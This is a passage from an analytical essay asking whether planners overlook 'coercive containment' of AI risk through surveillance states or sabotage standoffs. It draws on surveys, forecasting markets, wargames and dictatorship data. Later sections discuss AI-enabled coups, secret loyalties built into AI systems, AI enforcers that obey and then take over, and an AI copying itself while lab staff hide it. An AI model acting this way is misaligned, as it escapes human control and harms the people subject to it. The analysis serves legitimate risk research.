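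### Futures that embarrass the sponsor

A government that pays for scenarios will appear in most of them. It may be less comfortable with a scenario in which its own police successfully monitor private conversations for thirty years than with one about terrorists, reckless companies or a hostile foreign power.

Officials might reject such a scenario without meaning to censor it. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* observes that policymakers will find a scenario plausible only if the people in it behave as policymakers expect decision-makers to. Few ministers expect to use secret-police methods, so they may sincerely judge the story unrealistic, even if they would approve each step towards it after a terrible attack. The same text advises planners to value plausibility but not to limit themselves to the most plausible or conventional behaviour.

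The evidence for this explanation is thin, but the climate panel's 2000 scenarios show how much power a sponsor has. Their terms of reference ruled out new climate initiatives, so the scenarios could not assume that countries would meet their targets under the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut emissions. The purpose was to show what might happen without new climate policies, and there is no sign that anyone was avoiding embarrassment. Still, one line in the terms of reference excluded every future that depended on new climate initiatives, including one that many governments had officially promised to bring about.

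Sponsors can also influence the result by choosing who takes part. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, quote an earlier researcher's view that "in the end scenarios are always selective and political". They searched the Association for Computing Machinery's digital library for papers published between January 2015 and January 2025 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. After screening 555 records, they analysed 59 papers, 21 of which were mainly about AI.

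Only ten of the 59 papers used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats. Another twelve worked with marginalised groups, such as disabled people or refugees, to imagine how technology might develop, but only one of those twelve focused on AI. Participants had real control over the process in five of the 59. This matters because people who have been harmed by policing may find a lasting surveillance state easier to imagine than officials do.

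However, Barnett and colleagues studied why researchers use scenarios and who takes part, and did not record which futures the papers left out. They also looked only at computing research, which is very different from a defence ministry's planning for superintelligence. Their numbers show who tends not to take part, but it is a guess that different participants would have written about coercion.

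In AI governance, Sarma and colleagues urge planners not to build their plans around "comfortable, seemingly probable futures", though no warning in the field deals specifically with coercion. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and difficult, especially those nobody has properly prepared for. They point out that governments plan for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like those of 11 September 2001 even if they think such events unlikely.

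By that standard, a lasting surveillance state seems like a good candidate for a scenario. But Sarma and colleagues were mainly thinking about AGI arriving before institutions are ready for it. They also wrote largely for American policymakers, and they say a robust government strategy should, among other things, keep the United States' competitive advantage. By that measure, a future in which the United States stays ahead by coercing everyone else might count as a success.

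Some AI planners write about coercion by their own side or its allies. MIRI wrote about air strikes, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota wrote about sabotage, so sponsors' discomfort does not always keep the subject out. It may discourage writing about surveillance at home, which threatens voters, more than writing about force used abroad.

### Stories that need an ending

A story about a war or an AI takeover has an obvious ending, but in a story about a stable outcome, one year looks much like the next. Once the writer has described how surveillance cameras were installed, the important fact is that they stay in place. This may be why planners who describe a standoff tend to concentrate on the crisis that started it.

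Part of the theory behind scenario planning may also lead planners to leave these outcomes out. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* connects the method with the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who judged possible futures by plausibility rather than probability and concentrated on extreme outcomes. Judging by plausibility should make coercive containment easier to include, since planners wouldn't have to show that it is likely, but concentrating on extremes might exclude it, since thirty years of surveillance is less extreme than extinction.

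*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) criticizes AI stories more directly. It examines two accounts in which AI causes disaster gradually. In one, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights build up until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests.

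Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that both accounts rely on positive feedback, in which each problem makes the others worse. They leave out negative feedback, in which a problem provokes a reaction that reduces it, so society in both accounts slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is unrealistic because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back.

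Coercive containment depends on negative feedback. An attack frightens a government into watching more people, and the added surveillance stops the next attack. A scenario that leaves out such reactions cannot end in coercive containment. It can include surveillance only as another cause of collapse, as Kasirzadeh's list does, and not as something that might prevent collapse.

Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Governments might similarly impose harsh controls because they believe superintelligence is near, whether or not they are right. A grid whose drivers describe only the technology would leave out this possibility.

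Jedlička does not show that coercion would last, though. If people organise against AI companies, they may also organise against a surveillance state. He lists opposition and lock-in among the forces that could change the course of events, and concludes that the future could branch or reverse in more ways than the two academic accounts he examines allow. His criticism is specifically about AI, but it rests on a close reading of those two accounts, not on a survey of the scenario sets that planners use.

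The best-known experiments on scenarios suggest a different problem, which is that a detailed story can make almost anything seem likely. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, asked experts on politics to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. As Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* recounts, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

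The experts also raised their estimates for things that did not happen, so thinking about more futures made them less accurate. The effect was strongest when the people Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are usually better forecasters, made judgments in their own field. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big theory, were more likely to dismiss the odd possibilities and were more accurate as a result.

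Detail misleads because every added step makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. If a path to a surveillance state has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole path has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). A reader who finds every step believable may conclude that the outcome is more likely than not.

Tetlock's experiments were about Canada and Japan, and they did not test whether people prefer dramatic endings. If the effect carries over to AI, it could distort judgements in either direction. A planner may overrate catastrophe after reading three detailed stories about it and one sentence about a stable surveillance state, or overrate the surveillance state after reading ten vivid pages about it. People who argue that coercive containment is neglected have usually spent a long time imagining it, so they should be wary of the same effect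 in themselves.

One partial remedy is to make people's probabilities add up to 100%. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the Canadian total down to 100%, turning an estimate of 30% into 19%. But this would correct the individual estimates only if the exercise had inflated them all in the same proportion, which is unlikely when some futures get much more detail than others. It is probably better to check the total while making the estimates. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, describes a later forecasting project in which some participants learned to develop scenarios and were taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%. The training took less than an hour a year. This check works only if planners give probabilities, and both CFG and the climate panel chose not to.

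## How much weight forecasts, surveys and simulation games give them

Whether planners give bad but stable outcomes too little weight depends on how likely those outcomes are. A ministry with five scenarios can reasonably leave them out if their probability is 1%, but doing so is probably a serious mistake if it is 30%. This probability can't be estimated from history, so the available evidence comes from expert surveys, forecasts and simulation games.

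An estimate of how likely these outcomes are would have to give the probability that a future passes the tests of containment, coercion and persistence together. Several groups have estimated something close to the probability of coercion alone, but there appears to be no published estimate for all three.

### What experts believe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) made an early attempt to compare bad AI outcomes in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which Martin later used as the starting point for his scenarios. They asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five explanations and an "other" category. They sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020 (Martin dates it to 2019), and 75 replied. Three of the explanations involved AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. The fourth was a war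 that would not have become catastrophic without AI, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war.

The median answers for war and misuse were each between 10% and 12.5%, about the same as for the other three explanations. Respondents had to assume a catastrophe when giving these percentages. A researcher who thought AI had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and gave war a 12.5% share, would therefore put the chance of a catastrophic AI war at 1.25%.

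Because respondents had to assume a catastrophe, they could not assign a probability to coercion that prevents one. If a researcher was nearly certain that governments would impose thirty years of harsh surveillance, that it would stop every attack, and that it would then end, the results would not show that belief. A permanent surveillance state might count as a catastrophe, but one researcher could classify it as "misuse" and another as "other".

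The answers also varied widely. For every explanation, at least one respondent gave a share of 70% or more. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Clarke and colleagues warned that the explanations overlapped, and said people should treat the results only as "signposts" to what researchers found plausible. Martin later rated war as more plausible than stable totalitarianism.

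*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study about a nearer future. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks. For the risks they knew most about, they estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, first if governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, and then if they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

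| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% | 7% |

The estimated 18% chance of catastrophe from concentrated power within five years gives only limited support to the view that planners neglect tyranny, because the estimate also includes other outcomes. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on the scale of "authoritarian lock-in". The risk covers any concentration of power or wealth that AI brings about, including unfairly shared profits. An expert who expected an AI monopoly to cost everyone else more than $100 billion could therefore give the same answer as one who expected a permanent dictatorship.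 Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that lock-in might be comparable to a hundred million deaths instead of one million.

Experts thought practical measures would cut the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points and the risk from concentrated power by about seven. If mass surveillance were the main way to stop attacks, the risk from concentrated power would probably rise as the risk from attacks fell.

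But the study can't rule out such a trade-off. Saeri and colleagues kept their description of the measures very short because they worried that more detail would anchor the answers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. A weapons specialist could have been thinking of strict laboratory monitoring while a specialist in political power was thinking of competition law. Both could be right about the policy they had in mind without having considered how the monitoring would affect political power.

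One participant described concentrated power as perhaps the most persistent risk, because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to benefit from it, which further strengthens their position. The study does not estimate how persistent such power would be. Because its horizon was 2030, experts couldn't say much about whether a regime that began in 2029 would last.

Concern about concentrated power is also common among people who work on European policy. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), another Delphi study, 55% of panelists were especially concerned about it as a risk to democratic societies, compared with 46% for disinformation. These figures don't show how likely panelists thought either outcome was, since people can worry a lot about outcomes they consider unlikely.

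Shahar Avin, who has compared ways of exploring the future of AI, thinks surveys are useful mainly as a record of what people currently believe. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), Avin points out that all the estimates in a survey could be wrong in the same way. If the experts had never considered a police state that prevents terrorism, surveying ten times as many of them would not help.

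### Five worlds and the forecasts attached to them

Forecasters have put numbers on a broader set of outcomes, which includes good ones. The set comes from a blog post by Boaz Barak and Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist. Aaronson and Barak, in *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), describe these possibilities:

- **AI-Fizzle:** AI runs out of steam fairly soon and has a limited effect on society.
- **Futurama:** AI brings about a revolution as big as the industrial one. People still use it as a tool, and its effects are mostly good.
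- **AI-Dystopia:** the technology is much the same as in Futurama, but the results are bad. Governments and companies watch people far more closely, and a tiny elite gets rich while many others lose their jobs.
- **Singularia:** AI improves itself until it is like a new species, and it treats people well.
- **Paperclipalypse:** AI becomes just as powerful but is hostile or indifferent to people, and they die out.

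Aaronson and Barak add that people in AI-Dystopia lose the ability to refuse or undermine orders. They still use AI as a tool, so the risk of losing control of it is low because of the technology itself, and would stay low without the police. By the tests used here, most versions of AI-Dystopia are tyrannies whose surveillance isn't meant to contain a danger from AI.

Coercive containment could turn up in several of the other worlds instead. Aaronson and Barak wonder whether AI could "fizzle by political fiat", so a halt that governments enforce with air strikes might count as AI-Fizzle. They also say that a worldwide agreement to shut down AI development, enforced by armies, might be the only way to prevent Paperclipalypse if it were coming. They don't name the world that would follow such an agreement. A dictator who controls a superintelligence doesn't clearly fit any of their worlds either,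 because the AI systems in the two most advanced worlds act for themselves.

The post gives no probabilities, but two forecasting sites have since asked their users to estimate them. Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) asks which world people will be living in by 2050. Manifold's *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?*, a play-money market, uses 2150 instead.

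| World | Metaculus, for 2050 (mid-2025) | Manifold, for 2150 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% |

The Metaculus column combines the views of 230 forecasters. Later in 2025, when there were 245, the figures were 24.4% for AI-Dystopia, which had hardly moved, and 30.6% for Futurama. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the 2025 numbers may no longer reflect what forecasters think.

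The fall in AI-Dystopia from about 25% in 2050 to 9% in 2150 is weak evidence that dystopias usually end, because the two figures come from sites with different users. The person who set up the Manifold market also remarks that both dates are too far off for bettors to make a profit, so forecasters have very little reason to work out whether 9% should be 20%. The Manifold market's outcome will also depend on the opinion of whoever moderates the site in 2150.

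People could also disagree about the answer when the time comes. Aaronson and Barak note that some people might call the same future Futurama and others AI-Dystopia.

Estimating the chance of a bad but stable outcome from these forecasts also requires estimating the share of AI-Dystopia worlds in which coercion is containing an AI danger, and the share of those in which the arrangement lasts for decades. If the chance of AI-Dystopia is 25%, the result is about 6% when both shares are one half and 0.25% when both are one tenth. These shares are made up, and there is no good evidence for choosing between them. The true figure could also be higher than either result, because some bad but stable outcomes belong in AI-Fizzle or Futurama.

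Another small play-money market comes closer to the question of containment. Traders in Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* must assume that continued AI development leads to catastrophe by default, and bet on what prevented it. They gave 42% to an "AI winter", in which progress stalls, 30% to a benign superintelligence, 15% to an effective international moratorium and 13% to "other".

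Mutual sabotage and mass surveillance are not on the list, so traders who expected either would probably have to choose "other". An enforced halt would count as a moratorium whether it depended on consent or on bombing. Even a stalled industry could result from a war that destroyed the chip factories. So this market can't supply the missing number either, but its question is better because people have to explain what is keeping the danger low. Forecasters could improve it by adding options for surveillance, sabotage and war.

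### What happens when people play it out

Surveys and forecasts record what people expect to happen before anyone has had to react to events. In a role-play exercise, an organiser describes a starting situation and gives each player a part, such as the president of the United States or the head of an AI company. The players negotiate and make their moves, and the results carry into the next round. Avin considers such exercises among the most promising ways to explore the future of AI, provided they are realistic and draw on data and on several fields. They could be very useful for studying coercive containment, which depends on how governments react to attacks and to each other.

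Avin's work led to Intelligence Rising, a game in which players represent the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Baidu. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), people play it around a table with cards and dice, and the game's designers have been refining it since 2019. The article also reports that the games support the common worry that runaway competition will push people into adopting unsafe technology.

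In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring patterns in 43 games played over four years, relying on the experience of the people who ran the games. This is a reasonable way to find out which mistakes players keep making, but it doesn't measure how often games ended in war, domination by one side or a lasting agreement. There appears to be no published count of these endings.

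A count of how the games ended would be useful but not conclusive. Suppose 10 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games had ended in an armed standoff. Even if every game were an independent and fair test, the long-run share of standoffs could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 38%. That range would apply only to games with Intelligence Rising's particular rules and players, and the likelihood of a standoff in the real world may be very different.

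The AI Futures Project runs a similar exercise. It also seems to have published no tally of endings, but in two of its games the outcome depended heavily on the starting assumptions. In one, the American government was far more competent and more worried about AI than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, the players gave those qualities to China instead, and the AI systems won easily. China had little to offer an American government that didn't want to stop, and couldn't even persuade Brazil to back its proposal.

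The designers had therefore decided much of the result before play began. The player who represents the AI systems also draws the systems' goals from a prepared range, some harmful and some benign, so changing the range would probably change how often people lose. One person who played both games doubted that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the games.

In the game where China wanted to stop, missiles destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. CFG's "Hot war" scenario ends at about the same point, but the players had to carry on, and they noticed that Taiwan had become more important. If the world's factories normally add 5% to the stock of chips each month, and an attack destroys 80% of the stock, the next month's production adds 25% to what is left. Someone writing a scenario might not have thought of this, because a written scenario can end with the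 attack.

Stable outcomes are easier to write than to play, however. A writer can simply state that a standoff lasted twenty years, but players get a turn every round and want to use it, and a standoff in which everyone sits still for a few rounds would be dull to play. Games may therefore produce too many upheavals, although nobody seems to have tested this. The pause in the first AI Futures game also counted as a win for the humans, much as some written scenarios treat a halt as a success without describing how governments enforce it.

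Domestic coercion got more attention in a smaller exercise, described in *AGI × Animals Wargame*. In Warsaw in September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement tested their campaign plans against the arrival of AGI. In the game, political crackdowns made mass protest difficult, and governments that feared war were more concerned about unrest than about animals. This fits the argument that opponents of a coercive regime would find it hard to organise, even when their cause has nothing to do with AI.

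It is one game, though, and the organisers adapted it from the AI Futures Project's exercise, so it isn't independent evidence. They chose players for their influence on the animal movement and wrote the starting scenario, and they describe their own forecasting as amateur. Players in AI exercises tend to be people who already care about the subject, and they usually play presidents and chief executives. If nobody plays an ordinary citizen, players can easily overlook the burden of keeping order.

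A bigger problem is that the games are too short. The Warsaw game had four rounds in three hours, and the AI Futures game in which China wanted to stop began about nine months before superintelligence. Players can find out in that time whether a frightened government resorts to surveillance or missiles, but not whether its successors would still be using them thirty years later. A game that tested this would have to begin well after the crisis, perhaps in the regime's tenth year, and give at least one player the job of ending the regime.

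## Whether containment by surveillance or a single ruler would last

Role-play games end too early to show whether a coercive regime would last, so the evidence has to come from the history of dictatorships and from arguments about how AI would change them. Most of this work is about whether a regime would stay in power. A bad but stable outcome also requires the regime to keep the danger from AI low for as long as it rules. This is harder to study because no regime has had to do it yet.

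### How small yearly risks add up

If a regime has the same chance, h, of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)^T. If h is 2%, about 36% of such regimes would last 50 years and 13% would last 100. If h is 0.1%, about 90% would last 100 years.

Containment can also fail while the regime survives, for example if a hidden laboratory loses control of its AI. If such a failure has a separate 1% chance each year, the chance that both the regime and the containment survive a given year is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 97%, and the chance that both survive 50 years is about 22%.

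| Yearly risk | Lasts 30 years | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of collapse | 4% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |
| 4% chance of collapse | 29% | 13% | 2% |
| 2% chance of collapse | 55% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.1% chance of collapse | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 2% chance of collapse and 1% chance that containment fails | 40% | 22% | 5% |

The formula is crude because the risk to a real regime changes over time and each kind of failure can cause the other. A coup might leave the monitoring centres empty, and an escaped virus might bring down the government. But the formula shows that how long a regime would last depends heavily on whether AI could reduce the yearly risk from a few per cent to a small fraction of 1%.

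Uncertainty about the yearly risk that a regime will end makes very long survival more likely than the average risk implies. If a planner thinks yearly risks of 2% and 0.1% are equally likely, the regime's chance of lasting a century is the average of 13% and 90%, or about 52%. Averaging the two yearly risks first would give only 35%.

### Why totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote "The totalitarian threat" for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks. In extracts posted on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky. If it was luck,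 future rulers could learn from their predecessors' mistakes.

Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes fail to last mainly because of succession. Revolutions bring ruthless true believers to power, but a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists. In a later Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, he argues that the opportunists vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. These officials can also see that people in freer countries live better, which makes them doubt their own system. A ruler could keep foreign ideas away from potential successors, but the country would then risk falling dangerously behind its rivals.

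*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains how technology could remove each of these causes. Longer lifespans would postpone the succession, and better lie detectors would help a ruler promote only true believers. Surveillance would make it harder for anyone to act on their doubts. If one totalitarian government ruled the world, its officials would have no freer country to compare it with, and no foreign army could defeat it.

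Caplan worries most about world government, including world government proposed as protection against catastrophe. Bostrom, by contrast, argues for stronger global governance in his work on the vulnerable world hypothesis. In Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would end eventually. But Caplan was estimating the chance of a regime lasting a thousand years, not forever, so the two may disagree less than they seem to. Neither estimates the chance of a regime lasting thirty years or considers whether such a regime would contain a danger from AI.

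Caplan's explanation rests on very few cases, and North Korea fits it poorly. The Kim family has passed power from father to son twice, even though the country borders a much richer and freer one. Ageing may also matter less than Caplan suggests. The researcher Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged.

A milder regime may also be enough for coercive containment. China became much less totalitarian under Deng, but the Communist Party stayed in power. A new ruler could similarly close the prison camps and still have AI read everyone's messages, especially if officials believed this prevented attacks. Some successions would therefore end totalitarianism in Caplan's sense but leave the containment in place.

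### Preserved goals and loyal enforcers

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a much stronger claim in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), arguing that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. An institution that did this by force and greatly restricted freedom would be a bad but stable outcome.

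The first of the argument's three steps is that the institution could preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave room for dispute about what their authors meant, but an institution could store whole AI minds that understand the original goal and ask them about new cases. Computers can correct small copying errors, and keeping copies in many places would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

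The institution would also need enforcers who stay loyal. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials with aims of their own, but AI systems could do every essential job. The institution could test these systems in simulated crises and regularly reset them to an earlier state. It could also put important decisions to a vote among many copies with slightly different experiences. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority in a group of three would go wrong only about 0.03% of the time. The vote would help much less if the copies shared a flaw, as copies of the same system might well do.

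Finally, the institution would have to be safe from rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then run more AI systems than there are people, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons or forming a competing power. The main remaining threats they see are alien civilisations and usable resources eventually running out.

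They consider the steps about preserving goals and defeating rivals solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal. They argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build one. The argument assumes that researchers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably.

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a dominant ruler could first achieve a few decades of stability, then use that time to make the regime more secure. Suppose the yearly risk of collapse is 4% for ten years, 1% for the next twenty and 0.1% after that. The regime would have about a 51% chance of lasting a century, with most of the risk falling in the first thirty years. If the yearly risk stayed at 4%, the chance would be about 2%.

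### How a small group could come to rule

A coup normally needs the help of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn the authorities. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, explain how AI could remove that obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. The staff of an AI company could instead give their systems a secret loyalty, then wait for the army and the civil service to start using them. Or a small group might have sole access to AI good enough at hacking, weapons design and strategy to overpower everyone else.

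The same tools would help the group stay in power, since soldiers who could not refuse to carry out a coup would also have to obey later orders to fire on protesters. But an AI-enabled coup would lead to coercive containment only if the new rulers also kept some danger from AI low, for example by closing every rival laboratory.

*Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post, finds this threat convincing but notes that little empirical work exists on it. It discusses measures such as auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. Evidence about how long such a regime would last has to come from ordinary dictatorships, whose enforcers were human.

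### How long dictatorships have lasted

The typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and for nearly 25 years since then, according to figures from Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright that Democracy Digest reports. If these are average lifespans and the yearly risk of losing power is constant within each period, that risk fell from about 10% to 4%, and the chance of lasting thirty years rose from 4% to 29%.

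Digital technology may explain less of this than it seems to. The figures were published in 2020, when no dictatorship that began after 2000 could have been 25 years old, so the later figure must depend heavily on regimes that were already well established before most digital surveillance existed. A count of the regimes in power at a given time also overrepresents long-lived ones, because many shorter-lived regimes have already ended.

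*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) directly tested whether dictatorships that relied more on digital repression lasted longer. They lasted slightly longer, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because the data covered a fairly short period. These dictatorships also faced a lower risk of protest and made more use of torture and imprisonment.

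One possible explanation is that protest is only one way a regime can end. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* covers more than 2,000 regimes, including democracies, from 1789 to 2016. The most common endings were coups and changes guided by those in power. Cameras in public squares do little to prevent either. But digital tools can also help a ruler watch insiders. Frantz and colleagues note that Chinese censors often leave up posts about local corruption so that the leadership can see how its officials are performing.

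East Germany shows that a regime can watch its people very closely and still collapse. Frantz and colleagues cite an estimate that it had one spy for every 66 citizens. But it fell within months once Moscow would no longer use force to save it. AI could provide as much surveillance with far fewer people, but that would not replace a foreign protector.

The fall of a ruler doesn't always end the coercion. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz compiled data on 280 autocratic regimes and report that about half of all regime changes replace one autocracy with another. The new rulers would inherit the cameras and might keep using them. If regimes have a 4% yearly chance of collapse but half of their successors keep the surveillance, it has only about a 2% yearly chance of ending. Its chance of lasting 50 years would be 36%, compared with 13% for the original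 regime. Monitoring might still lapse for several weeks during a change of regime, which could be long enough for someone to misuse AI.

There may also be no single ruler to overthrow. *From Democracies to Autocracies* describes scattered surveillance systems for which no one is clearly responsible. These systems can become entrenched, though the study does not measure how long they last. It also found that human checks on such systems fail when the people using them do not follow the rules.

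### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government keep control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues combined records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition. They used 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and almost 3 million procurement contracts, according to MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*.

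Researchers found that police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest in an area rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the numbers usually vary), purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Police forces that had bought the technology also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of their recruits worked at desks. This supports the argument that AI lets a government rely on fewer enforcers.

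Testing whether the technology reduced unrest was harder. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside police control. They identified the weather conditions in which unrest was most likely, then checked whether those conditions led to less unrest where police already had more facial recognition.

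An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. AI bought by other parts of local government also had no such effect, which suggests that the result was not simply due to better-run cities buying more technology. The estimate for AI alone is not very precise, and it is statistically significant at the usual level in only two of the four versions of the analysis.

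This is good evidence that AI surveillance suppresses local unrest for a few months at a time, but weaker evidence that it keeps a regime in power for decades. Beraja and colleagues say their results do not mean that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Even a large effect on protest would leave other threats in place. For example, a regime might have a 4% yearly chance of collapse, with half of that risk coming from mass protest. If AI halved the risk from protest, the total would fall to 3%, and the chance of lasting 50 years would rise from 13% to 22%. For the regime to be likely to last a century, with a yearly risk of 0.1%, AI would also have to prevent nearly all coups, reforms and foreign defeats.

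### Regimes that last without containing anything

North Korea's government has stayed in power for more than 75 years and has built nuclear weapons in that time. A government can control its people very effectively and still add to the dangers that everyone else faces.

Rivalry gives autocrats a reason to do the same with AI. The historian Stephen Kotkin told the Dwarkesh Podcast that competition is existential for an autocratic regime every day. He argued that France could fall behind in AI without anyone questioning its system of government, but an autocrat who fell behind might look illegitimate. If Kotkin is right, in a world of several surveillance states, every ruler might stop the public from misusing AI while pushing his own laboratories to go faster. That might hold terrorism in check for decades without preventing a loss of control over AI.

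Surveillance can speed up AI development. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese firms produced about 49% more software in the two years after winning their first police contract in an area with recent unrest. Much of the extra software was for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. These firms make facial recognition software, which is far less advanced than superintelligence, but a government that wants to slow AI down may still be reluctant to restrict the industry that helps keep it in power.

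A single world ruler would have no foreign rivals to race, but could still miss a secret project. If twenty groups a year made a serious attempt to build a forbidden system, the authorities could miss only about one attempt in 2,000 to keep the yearly chance of failure at 1%. This would get harder if researchers kept finding ways to train dangerous models with less computing power, as they have so far.

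The most dangerous laboratory might be the ruler's own, because surveillance is aimed mainly at the public and officials in a harsh regime have good reason to hide bad news from their superiors. *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which a dictator's control becomes less effective as the information from advisers becomes more corrupt. A laboratory director who expects to be shot for an accident may report that all is well while an AI system is copying itself to other computers.

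AI could give the ruler better information, because software can check the laboratory's records and, unlike a person, isn't deterred by the threat of death. But people who know AI is reading their messages will become more careful about what they write. They might discuss the accident only in person, or not at all.

AGI might also speed up technological and social change, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that people could then live through many more wars and shifts of power in a single year. If events came five times as fast, a regime with a 2% yearly risk of collapse would face a risk of nearly 10%, and its chance of lasting 50 years would fall from 36% to less than 1%. Finnveden and colleagues see this as a reason for rulers to invest in stability early, but rulers might not manage it in time.

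### When the enforcers are machines

The argument that such a regime would last depends most heavily on enforcers who never disobey. A ruler who relies on AI for enforcement has to trust it with weapons, communications and the power to arrest people. If the AI has goals its developers did not intend, it may obey for years and then take over once nobody can stop it. One reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power with AI would make such a takeover much easier, because they could not readily use humans to keep the AI in check at the same time.

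If the AI did take over, the surveillance might continue, and an ordinary observer might notice no change. But the regime would have been overthrown by its own AI after preventing other people from building an uncontrollable one.

The people who run the AI could also turn on the ruler. Someone has to install updates, run the loyalty tests and decide what counts as disloyalty, and an engineer who can alter the tests may be a greater threat to the ruler than a general. A ruler could divide these jobs among several teams and let human officers shut the machines down. That would make an AI takeover less likely, but the regime would again depend on people who might refuse orders or stage a coup.

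## Whether containment by sabotage, threats or war would last

Two rival governments that hold each other back must each keep watching the other and stay able to hurt it. How long such a standoff could last depends on how well both can do this and on how much either would gain by breaking out of it. Unlike a single ruler, they don't have to trust people or machines to enforce the rules.

### What each side threatens

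In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that a government that learns a rival is close to superintelligence has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. The rival could use the system to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger.

A government trying to contain a rival's AI project would first use spies to find out how far it had got. Hackers or insiders might then secretly sabotage the training of the rival's models. If that failed, the government could openly attack the rival's data centres with cyberweapons, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the rival a chance to back down.

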